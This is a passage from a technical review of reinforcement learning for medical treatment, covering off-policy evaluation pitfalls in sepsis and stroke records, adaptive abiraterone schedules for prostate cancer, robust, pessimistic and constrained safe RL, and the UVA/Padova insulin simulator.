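At 0.5, about 94 in 100 databases of this size would contain no matching patient, and the estimate would be zero. In the others, a matching patient would get a weight of $2^{18}$, or 262,144. If that patient survived and survival is worth 100 points, the estimated value would be about 1,500 on a scale that ends at 100. The method is still unbiased because the rare, very large estimates balance the many zeros, but that doesn't make an estimate from a single database reliable.

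Real records in this group average about 14 steps, which helps a little. But short records are more likely than long ones to match the policy's choices at every step, so the estimate depends mostly on patients who recovered or died quickly.

### Three ways to steady the estimate

**Weighted importance sampling** divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

$$\hat{V}^{\pi}_{\text{W}} = \frac{\sum_i \rho_i\, G_i}{\sum_i \rho_i}.$$

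The estimate can no longer fall outside the range of the recorded outcomes, so a value of 1,500 is impossible, but it is biased when only a few records have much weight. If one patient has nearly all the weight, the estimate is roughly that patient's outcome. The AI Clinician's developers used this method, and a few heavily weighted survivors could produce a value as high as their estimate of 84.5.

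**Fitted Q-evaluation** uses a model instead of weights. Starting from the last stage, it regresses

$$r_t + \hat{Q}^{\pi}_{t+1}\big(s_{t+1}, \pi_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\big)$$

on the state and treatment at stage $t$. This is Q-learning with the policy's own treatment in place of the maximum, so it avoids the maximum's upward bias. It fails when the regression has the wrong shape or has to guess about treatments that clinicians hardly gave. If it pools the stages, it returns the same wrong forecast of 0.675.

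Fitted Q-evaluation is at least much better than using the values that a learning algorithm assigned to its own policy. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) found that those values were 5 to 131 times larger than the fitted estimates in about 450 training runs on stroke records.

**Doubly robust** estimates combine the two approaches. They start with the model's prediction and use weighted records to correct it:

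$$\hat{V}_t = \hat{V}^{\pi}(s_t) + \frac{\pi_t(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu_t(a_t \mid s_t)}\Big[r_t + \hat{V}_{t+1} - \hat{Q}^{\pi}(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

In the two-drug example, the pooled model's estimate of the strong drug's value at stage 2 is 0.625. Half of the patients at that stage received the drug, each with a weight of 2, and their outcomes average 0.45, which is 0.175 below the prediction. The average correction is ½ × 2 × (−0.175) = −0.175, which brings the estimate to the true 0.45. The corrected estimate is right on average if either the model or the behaviour policy is right, but biased if both are wrong. The ratios still multiply over the stages, so over a long horizon the estimate becomes noisy again, in proportion to the model's errors.

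*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) treats agreement between several methods only as a diagnostic, because the methods share assumptions. If illness severity is missing from the records, for example, they can all produce the same wrong estimate.

Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick (2024), in *EpiCare*, measured the errors in a simulation, where the policies' true values could be checked. They invented eight diseases with 16 treatments each and generated a randomised trial of 131,072 patients for every disease. They trained policies on these data, estimated the policies' values from a second set of the same size, and then tested the policies on 1,000 simulated patients. The table shows the typical error for two of the policies. For scale, on one disease the imitating policy actually scored about 24 and the best learner about 79.

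| Method | Error for a policy that imitates the trial's choices | Error for the best learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 2.3 | 37.7 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 2.3 | 10.7 |
| Regression model of returns | 12.3 | 106.4 |

The estimates were reasonable only for the two policies closest to the way the trial had assigned treatments. Weighted importance sampling did best for the strongest learner, but its error for another policy was 36.2. The conditions were favourable because treatment was randomised, episodes were short, and the trial was about 45 times larger than the largest SMART that Hargrave and colleagues know of. Policies are harder to evaluate from hospital records because treatment is not randomised and episodes are longer, although size is not a disadvantage.

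### When random doses win

A simple way to test an evaluation method is to have it score a policy that nobody would want. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) did this in *Position* with the sepsis data from MIMIC-III. Their ten policies included several reinforcement learning algorithms, a network trained only to imitate doctors, and naive rules such as choosing doses at random, giving no drugs or always giving the maximum. They ran 17,550 evaluations, using nine metrics and three reward designs on 13 groups of patients.

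Luo and colleagues found that the ranking of the algorithms changed with the metric and the reward, and that in some combinations the random policy beat the reinforcement learning algorithms. Doctors don't consider random doses of a vasopressor good treatment for sepsis, so a metric that scores them above the learned policies is mostly measuring something other than the quality of treatment. One likely source of the problem is the model's estimates for rare doses, which affect the random policy's score more than any other policy's. Luo and colleagues also criticised earlier studies for leaving out naive policies, which are needed to detect this problem.

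Later studies of evaluation cite this result, and some include a random policy. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses one as a sanity check and describes it as a lower bound on performance. A random policy is a useful check but not a lower bound, because an evaluation method can score random doses far too highly.

### Filling in treatments nobody gave

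In *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026) traced this effect in ICU-Sepsis, a widely used benchmark that turns MIMIC-III records into a fixed MDP. Researchers can calculate the exact value of any policy in this MDP. Survival is worth 1 and death 0, so a policy's value is the probability that a patient survives under it.

The benchmark has 713 states and 25 dose combinations, which make 17,825 state-dose pairs. It uses the records to estimate what happens next only for the 2,238 pairs that occur more than 20 times, about three doses per state. For the other 87%, it assumes by default that the dose works like the average of the state's common doses. Its software also offers a rule that assumes every rare dose kills the patient.

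A policy that picks doses at random has a survival probability of 0.78 under the first rule, about the same as the clinicians, and 0.01 under the second. It gives at least one rare dose to 99% of patients, so its value depends almost entirely on which rule is used.

Alif and colleagues use the two rules to set the ends of an interval for a policy's value. The death rule always gives a lower bound, because no outcome is worse than death. The averaging rule gives an upper bound if rare doses are no better than the average of the common doses they replace. Without that assumption, the upper bound is the value the policy would have if every patient who gets a rare dose survived.

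For example, suppose the best common dose in a state saves 90% of patients and the common doses average 80%. A policy gives the best common dose to 90% of patients and a rare dose to the rest. Its lower bound is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Its upper bound is 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.89 if rare doses have no hidden benefit, and 0.81 + 0.1 = 0.91 if they could save every patient. A policy that always gives the best common dose has a value of exactly 0.90. It beats the first policy if rare doses have no hidden benefit, but we cannot establish from the records alone that they have none.

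The same calculation for four policies on the real benchmark gives these survival probabilities.

| Policy | Patients who get a rare dose | Lower bound | Upper bound, no hidden benefit | Upper bound, no assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy using only common doses | 0% | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| A learned policy, free to use rare doses | 13% | 0.705 | 0.802 | 0.838 |
| Clinicians | 48% | 0.416 | 0.782 | 0.892 |
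| Random | 99% | 0.008 | 0.780 | 0.997 |

Alif and colleagues count one policy as certainly better than another only if its lower bound exceeds the other's upper bound. They compared policies from 20 learning methods on 50 simulated datasets. When at least one policy in a pair used rare doses, only 6.6% of comparisons were certain without an assumption. Assuming that rare doses have no hidden benefit raised this to 46.3%, but half of the comparisons that needed the assumption were no longer certain once rare doses had 9% of the largest benefit the records allow. For the learned policy in the table, a tenth of that largest benefit is less than half a percentage point of survival.

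Without the assumption, no policy was certain to beat the clinicians or even the random policy. The clinicians' interval is wider than necessary because the benchmark drops the outcomes of rare doses. Hospitals recorded how many of their patients survived, so an analyst with the original records could estimate the clinicians' value closely.

Alif and colleagues tested their intervals on a sepsis simulator with known dynamics. When the benchmark used the true transition probabilities for the common doses, none of 152,237 certified comparisons was wrong, including 41,907 that relied on the assumption of no hidden benefit. When they estimated those probabilities from simulated hospital stays, 10.6% were wrong. Most of these errors came from comparisons between two policies that used only common doses, so filling in rare doses did not cause them. The intervals treat the estimates for common doses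 as exact, but those estimates also contain errors.

### Gains that come from the patients

In an evaluation, a treatment can also look effective because the patients who received it already had good prospects. Rhee studied the choice of drugs that prevent further clots after a stroke, using 44,894 patients from a Korean registry. Each record has two decisions, one in the acute phase and one at discharge, and six possible treatments. The reward depends mainly on disability after three months, scored from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

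Under fitted Q-evaluation, the learned policy scored 0.0069 higher than the doctors (p = 0.048). Adding a penalty for early deterioration raised the gain to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). One point of disability equals 0.167 on this scale, so the larger gain is only 0.06 of a point, but its p-value could easily have supported a published claim of improvement.

Rhee then predicted each patient's disability from facts known before treatment and rewarded only the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. With the same correction for early deterioration, the gain fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.29).

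A drug can look beneficial because doctors tend to give it to patients with a better prognosis. Suppose half of the patients have mild strokes and score 0.9 on average, and half have severe strokes and score 0.5. Two drugs work equally well, but doctors give the first to 80% of mild cases and 20% of severe ones. Patients on the first drug average 0.82, compared with 0.7 for all patients. A model that leaves out severity will forecast a gain of 0.12 from giving everyone the first drug. Subtracting each patient's expected score, given their severity, reduces the gain to zero.

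In theory, the correction should not have changed Rhee's comparison. The prediction uses only facts known before treatment, so subtracting it shifts the value of every policy by the same amount. If the gain shrinks, the evaluation had not fully separated severity from the drugs' effects, even though the state had 421 variables. Some of the fall may have another cause, because the corrected reward also dropped separate terms for death and excellent recovery. An analysis of disability after one year gives stronger evidence of incomplete separation, because neither version had those terms and the gain still fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

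A standard sensitivity analysis, the E-value, did not catch the problem. It measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. The E-value for the gain of 0.0101 was 18.37, which looks reassuring, but the problem involved severity, which was recorded.

Rhee estimates that the correction could also remove up to 27% of a real benefit, but this would not change the conclusion. The result may be specific to these hospitals, which already followed guidelines closely, so a policy had little to improve. The test also barely involved sequential decisions, since 98.3% of the state variables were the same at both decisions.

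### Copying the end of treatment

The AI Clinician's developers tried to exclude dying patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment. The records of such patients show very poor readings followed by falling doses. Ren and Liao (2026) studied what happens when a model learns from these records in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*.

Researchers compared two models. One imitates doctors and takes the patient's previous doses as input, while the other uses only the patient's condition and learns values with a penalty on unfamiliar doses. The imitating model scored better on the usual measures. Its doses were much closer to the doctors', and it scored 65.29 on fitted Q-evaluation, against 63.43 for the other model.

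Ren and Liao then changed one recorded reading at a time to see how the doses changed. They raised blood lactate, a sign that the organs are short of oxygen, through 15 levels. Guidelines recommend more intensive treatment as lactate rises. The second model increased treatment by about 10%, while the imitating model cut it by about 15% before partly reversing the cut at the highest levels. On newer records from the same hospital, the imitating model also gave less vasopressor for low blood pressure with a fast heartbeat and high lactate than for low blood pressure alone.

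Fitted Q-evaluation missed this because it averages over recorded patients, and a policy that stays close to the doctors' decisions gets a value close to theirs, whatever their reasons were. It is plausible that the model learned to copy doctors withdrawing treatment, but this is unproven because no label shows which patients were receiving comfort care. The test also creates patients with very high lactate and otherwise ordinary readings, who may not exist. The second model's training gave extra weight to decisions in which doctors gave a drug, which may partly explain why it passed. Ren and Liao treat the audit as a screen that a policy must pass before prospective testing on patients, and they do not claim that passing it shows better outcomes.

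### Checks worth reporting

Effective sample size shows how many patients really support a weighted estimate:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \rho_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \rho_i^2}.$$

If 99 patients have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 50, the effective sample size is 8.5 patients instead of 100. Rhee suggests using importance sampling only if the effective sample size is at least 10% of the actual sample. The stroke policy reached 0.21%, or about 94 of 44,894 patients. It had only two stages, but doctors had given the most common treatment 35 times as often as the rarest, so rare treatments can make an estimate unreliable even over a short horizon. None of the sepsis policies that Sun and Tang judged on one-hour records would meet the 10% threshold either, since the best had an effective sample size of 50 out of roughly 2,750 patients.

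The second check is support, measured as the share of patients to whom the policy would give at least one rarely recorded treatment. Alif and colleagues recommend publishing this share for every policy, along with the counts behind it. Developers can also keep the policy close to the recorded treatments from the start, for instance by pessimistic learning, which lowers the estimated value of treatments with little data. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) instead uses a language model trained on doctors' decisions to propose likely doses and a separate model of long-term value to choose among them. The language model gives an exact probability to each of the 25 dose combinations, so the policy probabilities needed for importance sampling are known.

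Analysts can test the weights by checking balance, meaning whether the weighted patients resemble the whole group. Suppose the records cover 100 sturdy and 100 frail patients, and doctors gave a drug to 80 of the sturdy and 20 of the frail. Weights of 1/0.8 and 1/0.2 make the treated patients equivalent to 100 of each. If the analyst wrongly assumes that everyone had a 50% chance of treatment, the weighted group has 160 sturdy patients and 40 frail ones, which doesn't match the whole group. The check works only for recorded variables, so passing it does not rule out hidden confounding.

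*Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (Spear, Pope and Sebire, 2026) applied this check to the sepsis records, comparing patients who had received different sequences of doses. On test data, weighting made the groups more alike for only the first two of up to 18 steps. When the analysis considered only fluid doses, which cuts the options at each step from 25 to five, weighting helped for four steps. With 25 options, there are 15,625 possible dose sequences after three steps, nearly one for each patient in the database, so there are few patients to compare for each sequence.

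Analysts often cap large weights or divide them by their average, and with either method the groups falsely appeared balanced throughout. For example, if the cap is 1,000 and doctors gave each recorded dose with probability 0.5, every patient's weight hits the cap from the tenth step on. All the weights are then equal, so the check compares unweighted groups. Spear and colleagues conclude that either the sepsis studies are biased or the check fails over long horizons. Their model of doctors' choices was only moderately accurate, which may explain some of the imbalance. An honest analyst would report balance at each step using uncapped weights, and would trust the estimate only for as long as the groups stay balanced.

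Finally, an evaluation should report an interval that accounts for both missing treatments and limited data, rather than a single number. Alif and colleagues found limited data harder to account for. When they resampled the simulated hospital stays to widen their intervals, wrong certified comparisons fell from 11.0% to 2.4%, but only about half of all comparisons could still be certified. Intervals with guaranteed 95% coverage were right every time, but with 2,000 to 10,000 hospital stays they spanned at least 94% of the possible values and could not distinguish between any two policies.

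## Treatment breaks in prostate cancer and guarding against a wrong model

Some researchers try to build policies that still perform acceptably when their model is wrong, because past records leave so much doubt about how a policy would perform. Advanced prostate cancer is a useful case for studying these methods. Drugs such as abiraterone work well at first but nearly always fail, because resistant cells take over the tumour. Doctors cannot see this directly.

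### Why the same dose stops working

Abiraterone blocks the production of testosterone, which most prostate cancer cells need to grow. Some cells can grow without it, but before treatment these resistant cells are usually a small minority, competing with the sensitive cells for space and nutrients. Continuous treatment removes their competitors. Adaptive therapy pauses the drug while many sensitive cells are still alive, so that they limit the growth of the resistant ones. This depends on resistance being a disadvantage when there is no drug. *Adaptive cancer therapy*, a 2025 review, describes the hypothesis that resistant cells then waste energy on their defences.

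Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*, describe this competition with two equations. Let $S$ and $R$ be the numbers of sensitive and resistant cells, and let $u$ be 1 when the patient is on the drug and 0 when not:

$$\frac{dS}{d\tau} = r_S S\left(1 - \frac{S+R}{\kappa(1-\lambda u)}\right), \qquad \frac{dR}{d\tau} = r_R R\left(1 - \frac{\alpha S + R}{\kappa}\right).$$

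The body can support $\kappa$ = 10,000 cells, in arbitrary units. The drug cuts this capacity by 95% for sensitive cells ($\lambda = 0.95$) and leaves it unchanged for resistant ones. Sensitive cells grow by up to 2.1% a day and resistant cells by up to 1.2%. The competition parameter $\alpha$ is 6, so one sensitive cell slows the resistant population's growth as much as six resistant cells would.

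Resistant cells therefore decline whenever $6S + R$ is above 10,000. With 2,000 sensitive and 200 resistant cells, the sum is 12,200 and the resistant cells shrink by about 0.3% a day. If treatment has cut the sensitive cells to 500, the sum is 3,200 and the resistant cells double in about 12 weeks.

Doctors monitor the tumour by measuring prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood protein that roughly tracks the total number of tumour cells. Suppose two patients each have 1,000 cells and so the same PSA, but one has 10 resistant cells and the other has 900. On the drug, the first patient's tumour shrinks by about 2% a day, while the second patient's grows by about 0.7% a day. A model that uses only today's PSA as the state would average these two patients' responses, much as the pooled table did in the two-drug example. Adding the stage number would help only partly, because patients start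 treatment with different shares of resistant cells. Past PSA readings are more informative, since a slow fall during the last course of the drug is a sign of resistance.

### The AT50 rule

The simplest adaptive rule, AT50, stops abiraterone when PSA falls below half its pretreatment value and restarts it when PSA returns to the pretreatment value. *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2022) reports a pilot trial of this rule at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida. The trial compared 17 men on adaptive therapy with 16 who met the same entry criteria but had chosen standard continuous treatment. The median time until scans showed progression was 33.5 months with adaptive therapy and 14.3 months with continuous treatment. Median survival was 58.5 months with adaptive therapy and 31.3 months with continuous treatment.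 The men on adaptive therapy were off the drug 46% of the time.

These differences are large, but the team did not randomise the men, and it picked the comparison group by reviewing charts. It also counted progression differently in the two groups. If scans showed progression during a break, the man restarted abiraterone and could stay in the trial, so his progression counted only if it happened on the drug. For men on continuous treatment, the first progression counted. Survival does not have this problem and also favoured adaptive therapy, but the men in the adaptive group may have been healthier or more closely monitored.

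Earlier evidence on treatment breaks is less encouraging. A randomised trial of intermittent hormone therapy could not establish that breaks were no worse than continuous treatment, according to a 2026 review, *Survivorship Challenges in Metastatic Prostate Cancer in the Era of Prolonged Survival*. Zhang and colleagues reply that men in such trials took breaks only after eight months of continuous treatment, and only if their PSA had fallen to a normal level. By then, they argue, too few sensitive cells were left to compete with resistant ones. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on simulations run after the results were known.

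They make a similar criticism of their own trial. Doctors waited for scans to confirm a response, so some men stayed on the drug for weeks or months after they should have stopped, even though their PSA was below 10% of its original value. In the simulations, stopping late did a lot of harm, while restarting late did very little.

The Anticancer Fund's *Adaptive therapy in metastatic prostate cancer* describes a plan to randomly assign 168 men to continuous or adaptive treatment with abiraterone or a similar drug, enzalutamide. The *ANZadapt* page of ANZUP, the Australian and New Zealand group that leads the trial, lists the trial as in follow-up.

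### A schedule learned from virtual patients

AT50 uses the same two thresholds for everyone and reacts only to the latest PSA reading. Xie and colleagues used reinforcement learning to look for a better policy. In their simulation, a doctor sees the patient every 28 days for about five years and decides each time whether to give abiraterone until the next visit. Every policy must treat at the first visit and whenever PSA is at or above its original value. The reward is 1 for each month before progression, which they define as the tumour reaching 120% of its original size. The policy is a neural network with a memory, so it can use all earlier readings and treatments.

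The researchers created virtual patients by randomly varying the starting cell numbers estimated for 32 real patients, 17 from the pilot trial and 15 from its comparison group. The table shows results for 1,000 virtual patients who were not used to train the policy.

| | Continuous | AT50 | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average months without progression | 15.81 | 29.58 | 50.35 |
| Gain over continuous treatment | – | 13.77 | 34.54 |
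| Patients harmed | – | 28.4% | 0.2% |
| Months on the drug | 100% | 28.7% | 30.3% |
| Separate courses of treatment | 1.0 | 6.2 | 12.9 |

A patient counts as harmed if their cancer progresses more than three months earlier than it would have on continuous treatment. This comparison is possible only in a simulator, because a real patient can follow only one schedule.

The learned policy uses about as much drug as AT50 but spreads it over twice as many courses. This probably helps because a small tumour can grow by 79% in 28 days off the drug. If PSA is at 70% of its original value at one visit, AT50 continues the break, and by the next visit the tumour may be at 125%, past the limit. A policy that restarts earlier avoids this.

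These results depend heavily on the definition of progression. Xie and colleagues also tried counting growth only while the patient is on the drug, much as the pilot trial did. AT50 then reached 52.60 months instead of 29.58. The learned policy reached 53.79, the same as a rule that withholds the drug whenever the constraints allow. Changing the definition moved AT50's result by more than the learned policy's entire advantage over it. It may also explain why Zhang and colleagues' simulations found that nobody in their adaptive group would have done better on continuous treatment, while Xie and colleagues found that AT50 harmed 28% of the 32 real patients they simulated.

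### When the PSA reading is wrong

The learned policy treats each PSA reading as exact, but readings vary with the laboratory and the patient's own biology, so a change of less than about 19% between two readings may mean nothing. When Xie and colleagues added random errors of up to about 20% to every reading, the learned policy's result fell from 50.35 to 32.96 months, and the policy harmed 14.4% of patients. AT50's result fell to 16.46 months, barely better than continuous treatment, and it harmed 43.8%.

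A measurement error can delay restarting treatment. If the tumour is at 120% of its original size and the PSA reading is too low by the maximum error, PSA appears to be at 98%, so AT50 keeps the patient off the drug after progression. In the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, letting PSA rise above its original value did no harm, so part of AT50's collapse also depends on how Xie and colleagues defined progression.

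Training the policy on noisy readings recovered most of the loss. When the readings contained errors, it reached 44.49 months and harmed 2.0% of patients. With exact readings it reached 45.94 months, about four months less than the policy trained without noise.

### Planning for the worst model in a set

A larger worry is that the equations have the wrong parameters. *Integrating evolutionary dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2017) first reported the trial, with a model of three competing cell types. Planning for the trial assumed that $\alpha$ was about 2, but later data pointed to 6. In the earlier example, with 2,000 sensitive and 200 resistant cells, the resistant population shrinks if $\alpha$ is 6 but grows by 0.7% a day if it is 2. The team had expected resistant cells to take over after 2 to 20 cycles with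 $\alpha$ at 2, whereas at 6 treatment could in theory control the tumour indefinitely.

Worst-case, or robust, optimisation chooses a policy for a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible models instead of a single one:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ V^{\pi}_{P}.$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{P}$ is the value of policy $\pi$ if the patient's illness follows model $P$. The policy that solves this problem has a value at least as high as the problem's optimal value under every model in the set.

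In the two-drug example, the robust choice depends on which recovery rates the set covers. Giving the strong drug and then the mild one is worth $0.54 + 0.4q$, where $q$ is the strong drug's recovery rate at stage 1, assuming that patients who no longer recover stay ill. Giving the mild drug twice is always worth 0.66. If the set covers recovery rates from 0.4 to 0.7, the worst case for the strong drug is 0.70, so the robust choice is to start with the strong drug. If the set extends down to 0.2, the worst case is 0.62, so the robust choice is the mild drug twice, which lowers the value by 0.16 if the strong drug still works as before. If the analyst chose the narrower set and the rate then fell to 0.2, patients would get 0.62, less than the guaranteed minimum of 0.70.

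Xie and colleagues used 32 versions of the tumour model, with different values for competition and growth. During training, an adversary (a second neural network) picks the version in a fraction $\rho$ of months to make the policy fail. In the other months, the simulator picks a version at random. The table gives the average months without progression for a policy trained with $\rho = 0.25$.

| Condition | Continuous | AT50 | Standard learned policy | Robust policy |
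|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model correct | 15.81 | 29.58 | 50.35 | 48.77 |
| Version random every month | 16.11 | 19.04 | 45.74 | 53.31 |
| Adversary picks in 25% of months | 15.68 | 17.92 | 39.12 | 46.57 |
| Adversary picks every month | 12.72 | 11.65 | 17.46 | 23.26 |
| Errors in PSA | 15.81 | 16.46 | 32.96 | 38.65 |

The robust policy loses only 1.58 months when the model is correct and gains about 7.5 months when parameters vary. It also helps with PSA errors, although its training did not include them. Its harm rate stayed below 2% under every parameter shift, while the standard learned policy's rose from 0.2% to 29.1%.

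The robust policy did as well on 32 unseen versions, but these came from the same distribution, with $\alpha$ between about 2 and 18. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, adaptive therapy failed outright at $\alpha = 0.8$, which is below this range. Every version also uses the same two equations, in which sensitive cells never become resistant, so no parameter setting represents a tumour that develops resistance that way during treatment. And since the adversary is a trained network, it may not find the worst case, so the last three-way comparison could still overstate the policies' performance.

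### Pessimism about rarely seen treatments

Worst-case optimisation needs a set of models, which biologists can supply for a tumour but perhaps not for sepsis. Pessimistic learning takes its caution from the data instead. Suppose $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ is the estimated value of treatment $a$ in state $s$, and $\Gamma(s,a)$ is a margin wide enough that, with high probability, every estimate is within its margin of the truth. The policy then picks the treatment with the best lower bound:

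$$\hat{\pi}(s) = \arg\max_{a}\ \big[\hat{Q}(s,a) - \Gamma(s,a)\big].$$

For a single decision, the loss compared with the best treatment $a^*$ is at most $2\Gamma(s,a^*)$. This is because the chosen treatment's value is at least its lower bound, which is at least as high as the lower bound of $a^*$, and that is at most $2\Gamma(s,a^*)$ below the true value of $a^*$. The limit on the loss does not depend on uncertainty about the other treatments. An ordinary learner lacks this protection, because a large overestimate for any rare treatment can mislead it.

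The width of the margin is hard to choose. In a simulated example, Zhou and colleagues varied a constant that multiplies the margin from 0 to 10 and found that the quality of the policy depended heavily on it. A constant that is too small gives no protection where data are thin, and one that is too large penalises good treatments that have enough data. They replace the constant with a Bayesian calculation, which takes the lowest value compatible with the data at a chosen confidence level, such as 95%. This removes the need to tune the constant, but the statistical model must still fit the data. Standard benchmarks may not show whether the caution was worthwhile, because some treat a rare dose as if it were an average one.

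Pessimism would probably not have led to adaptive therapy. If nearly every recorded patient took abiraterone continuously, the estimates for treatment breaks would have wide uncertainty margins, and the policy would avoid the breaks.

The margin also measures only the error from having limited data, so pessimism does not protect against drift. With 10,000 old records of the strong drug, the margin is narrow and the policy still recommends the drug, even if resistance has since cut its recovery rate to 0.2.

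### Limits on harm

A constrained MDP keeps harm separate from benefit. Each kind of harm $j$ has its own cost function $c_j$, and the policy must keep the expected total cost below a limit $d_j$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ V^{\pi}_{r} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^{\pi}_{c_j} \le d_j \ \text{ for every } j.$$

Clinicians can debate a limit on hours of low blood pressure more easily than a penalty in points, like the 30 points per hazardous decision that the AI Clinician's developers found by trial and error. But if the limit is an average of one hour of dangerously low pressure per patient, a policy can meet it even when 99 patients have none and one has 100 hours.

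The policy also meets the limit only in the model used to calculate it. Xie and colleagues measured harm without constraining it. Their standard learned policy harmed 0.2% of patients when the model was correct, which would have met a 5% limit, but it harmed 8.9% when the tumour's parameters varied at random from month to month.

### Keeping patients in familiar states

A sequence of common treatments can still take a patient into a condition that the records hardly cover. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, therefore limit states as well as treatments. Their method, OGSRL, first learns a "guardian", a classifier that draws the smallest region containing most of the recorded pairs of state and treatment. The guardian's output $\hat{g}(s,a)$ is 0 inside the region and 1 outside it. OGSRL then solves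 the constrained problem above with one more limit:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h} \gamma^{h}\, \hat{g}(s_h, a_h)\Big] \le d_g.$$

The limit on this sum also limits the chance of ever leaving the region, because the probability of at least one excursion cannot exceed the expected number of excursions. Over 18 decisions with $\gamma = 0.99$, setting $d_g$ to 0.042 keeps that chance below 5%. Even a 1% risk at each decision would let about 17% of patients leave the region at some point.

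Yan and colleagues prove that, with enough recorded pairs, the learned region lies inside the true support with high probability, but the number their formula requires looks too small. The formula is $N > \sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2(\alpha_c - \alpha))}$, where $\delta$ is the chance of failure and $\alpha_c - \alpha$ is a safety gap in the share of pairs left outside the region. With a gap of 0.01 and 95% confidence, 13 pairs would be enough to map the support of intensive care treatment. Hoeffding's inequality, the usual tool for such proofs, would require about 15,000, and more would be needed if successive readings from one patient are alike. The proof also covers a polynomial classifier, but the experiments used simpler density and nearest-neighbour methods.

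Yan and colleagues estimate from MIMIC-III sepsis records that OGSRL would cut mortality by 78% compared with clinicians. About a fifth of the patients in the AI Clinician study died, so the same reduction there would leave a death rate of about 5%. The 78% figure is retrospective and has the weaknesses of all such estimates over long horizons.

Changes in dynamics can make the guardian fail in two ways. Patients may drift out of the region more often than the estimated model predicts, which the guardian could at least detect if it kept running during treatment. They may also stay inside it while the treatment stops working. A man with a familiar PSA on a familiar dose of abiraterone is well within the region even if his tumour is now mostly resistant, so the guardian, which detects only unusual situations, would not detect the resistance.

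### Safety between two visits

All these limits apply at decision points, but patients can deteriorate between them. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, require the patient's condition $x_t$ to stay in a safe range at every moment until the end of treatment, with high probability:

$$\Pr\{g(x_t) \le 0 \ \text{ for all } t \in [0,T]\} \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

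Here $g$ is positive when the patient is in danger, and $\alpha$ is now the accepted risk. The policy chooses both the treatment and the time of the next visit, with a limit on the number of visits. Since doctors can check only at visits, the method makes each check stricter by a margin that covers the worst likely change before the next visit.

Suppose blood lactate must stay below 8.5 mmol/L, can rise by at most 0.3 an hour under the chosen treatment, and may jump by a further 0.5 for unpredictable reasons. A patient whose next visit is in four hours must then have a lactate of at most 8.5 − 1.2 − 0.5 = 6.8. If the next visit is in one hour, the limit is 7.7. A patient with a lactate of 7.5 therefore needs either a visit sooner than four hours or a different treatment.

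The guarantee needs one bound on how fast the patient can change and another on unpredictable disturbances. Either the check or the disturbance bound can fail at each visit, so keeping the total risk to 5% over eight visits means allowing each a failure probability of only 0.05/16, or about 0.3%, per visit. If only the average square of the disturbances is known, the margin must cover a disturbance about 18 times the typical size, which may leave no treatment that passes the check. If large disturbances are as rare as in a normal distribution, covering those up to about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean is enough.

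Wang and colleagues tested the method in a simulator built from the sepsis records of one representative patient, with eight visits. Policies trained by a standard constrained algorithm kept lactate safe in 100% of runs when they could choose the visit times and in 0.6% when visits were evenly spaced. With free timing but no constraint, the figure was 25.8%, so both the constraint and free timing seem necessary. Free timing helped much more here than in the MedGym experiments, where it brought no clear gain in safety.

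However, the experiments do not really test the guarantee, because they used one fixed margin instead of the calculated one and measured safety only from the twentieth hour. For the data-based version, Wang and colleagues estimate how far a patient may move between visits from the difference between the readings at each visit. If a patient's lactate rises from 6 to 9 and returns to 6 before the next visit, this counts as no change, even though the method is supposed to prevent this kind of event. If the illness speeds up, margins learned from earlier patients will be too small, and the check will keep passing patients who become unsafe before their next visit.

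## Insulin dosing from simulator to hospital ward

Insulin dosing is in several ways easier to learn than treatment for sepsis or cancer. A dose takes effect within hours, so a mistake shows up the same day, whereas the AI Clinician's only reward depended on 90-day survival. Blood glucose is easy to measure and has a widely used target range, 3.9 to 10 mmol/L. Physiologists also understand the process well enough to write equations for it.

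The safe range of insulin doses is narrow because too much insulin can lower glucose enough to cause abnormal heart rhythms, brain damage and death. The right dose also keeps changing. In *Circadian variability of insulin sensitivity*, Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues gave 20 people with type 1 diabetes the same meal at breakfast, lunch and dinner. Insulin worked less well at breakfast, but the difference was not statistically significant in this small group. Glucose can also rise before dawn without any food. Illness and surgery make the body resist insulin, and this effect fades as the patient recovers, so a dose that was right at first may be too high a few days later.

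### The UVA/Padova simulator

Researchers at the University of Virginia and the University of Padova turned the known physiology into a simulator of type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes little or no insulin of its own. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, describe its equations. They follow carbohydrate through the stomach and gut into the blood, insulin from under the skin to the blood and liver, and glucose from the blood into the tissues. For example, the liver releases glucose at the rate

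$$\text{EGP}(t) = k_{p1} - k_{p2}\,G_p(t) - k_{p3}\,X^L(t) + \xi\,X^H(t).$$

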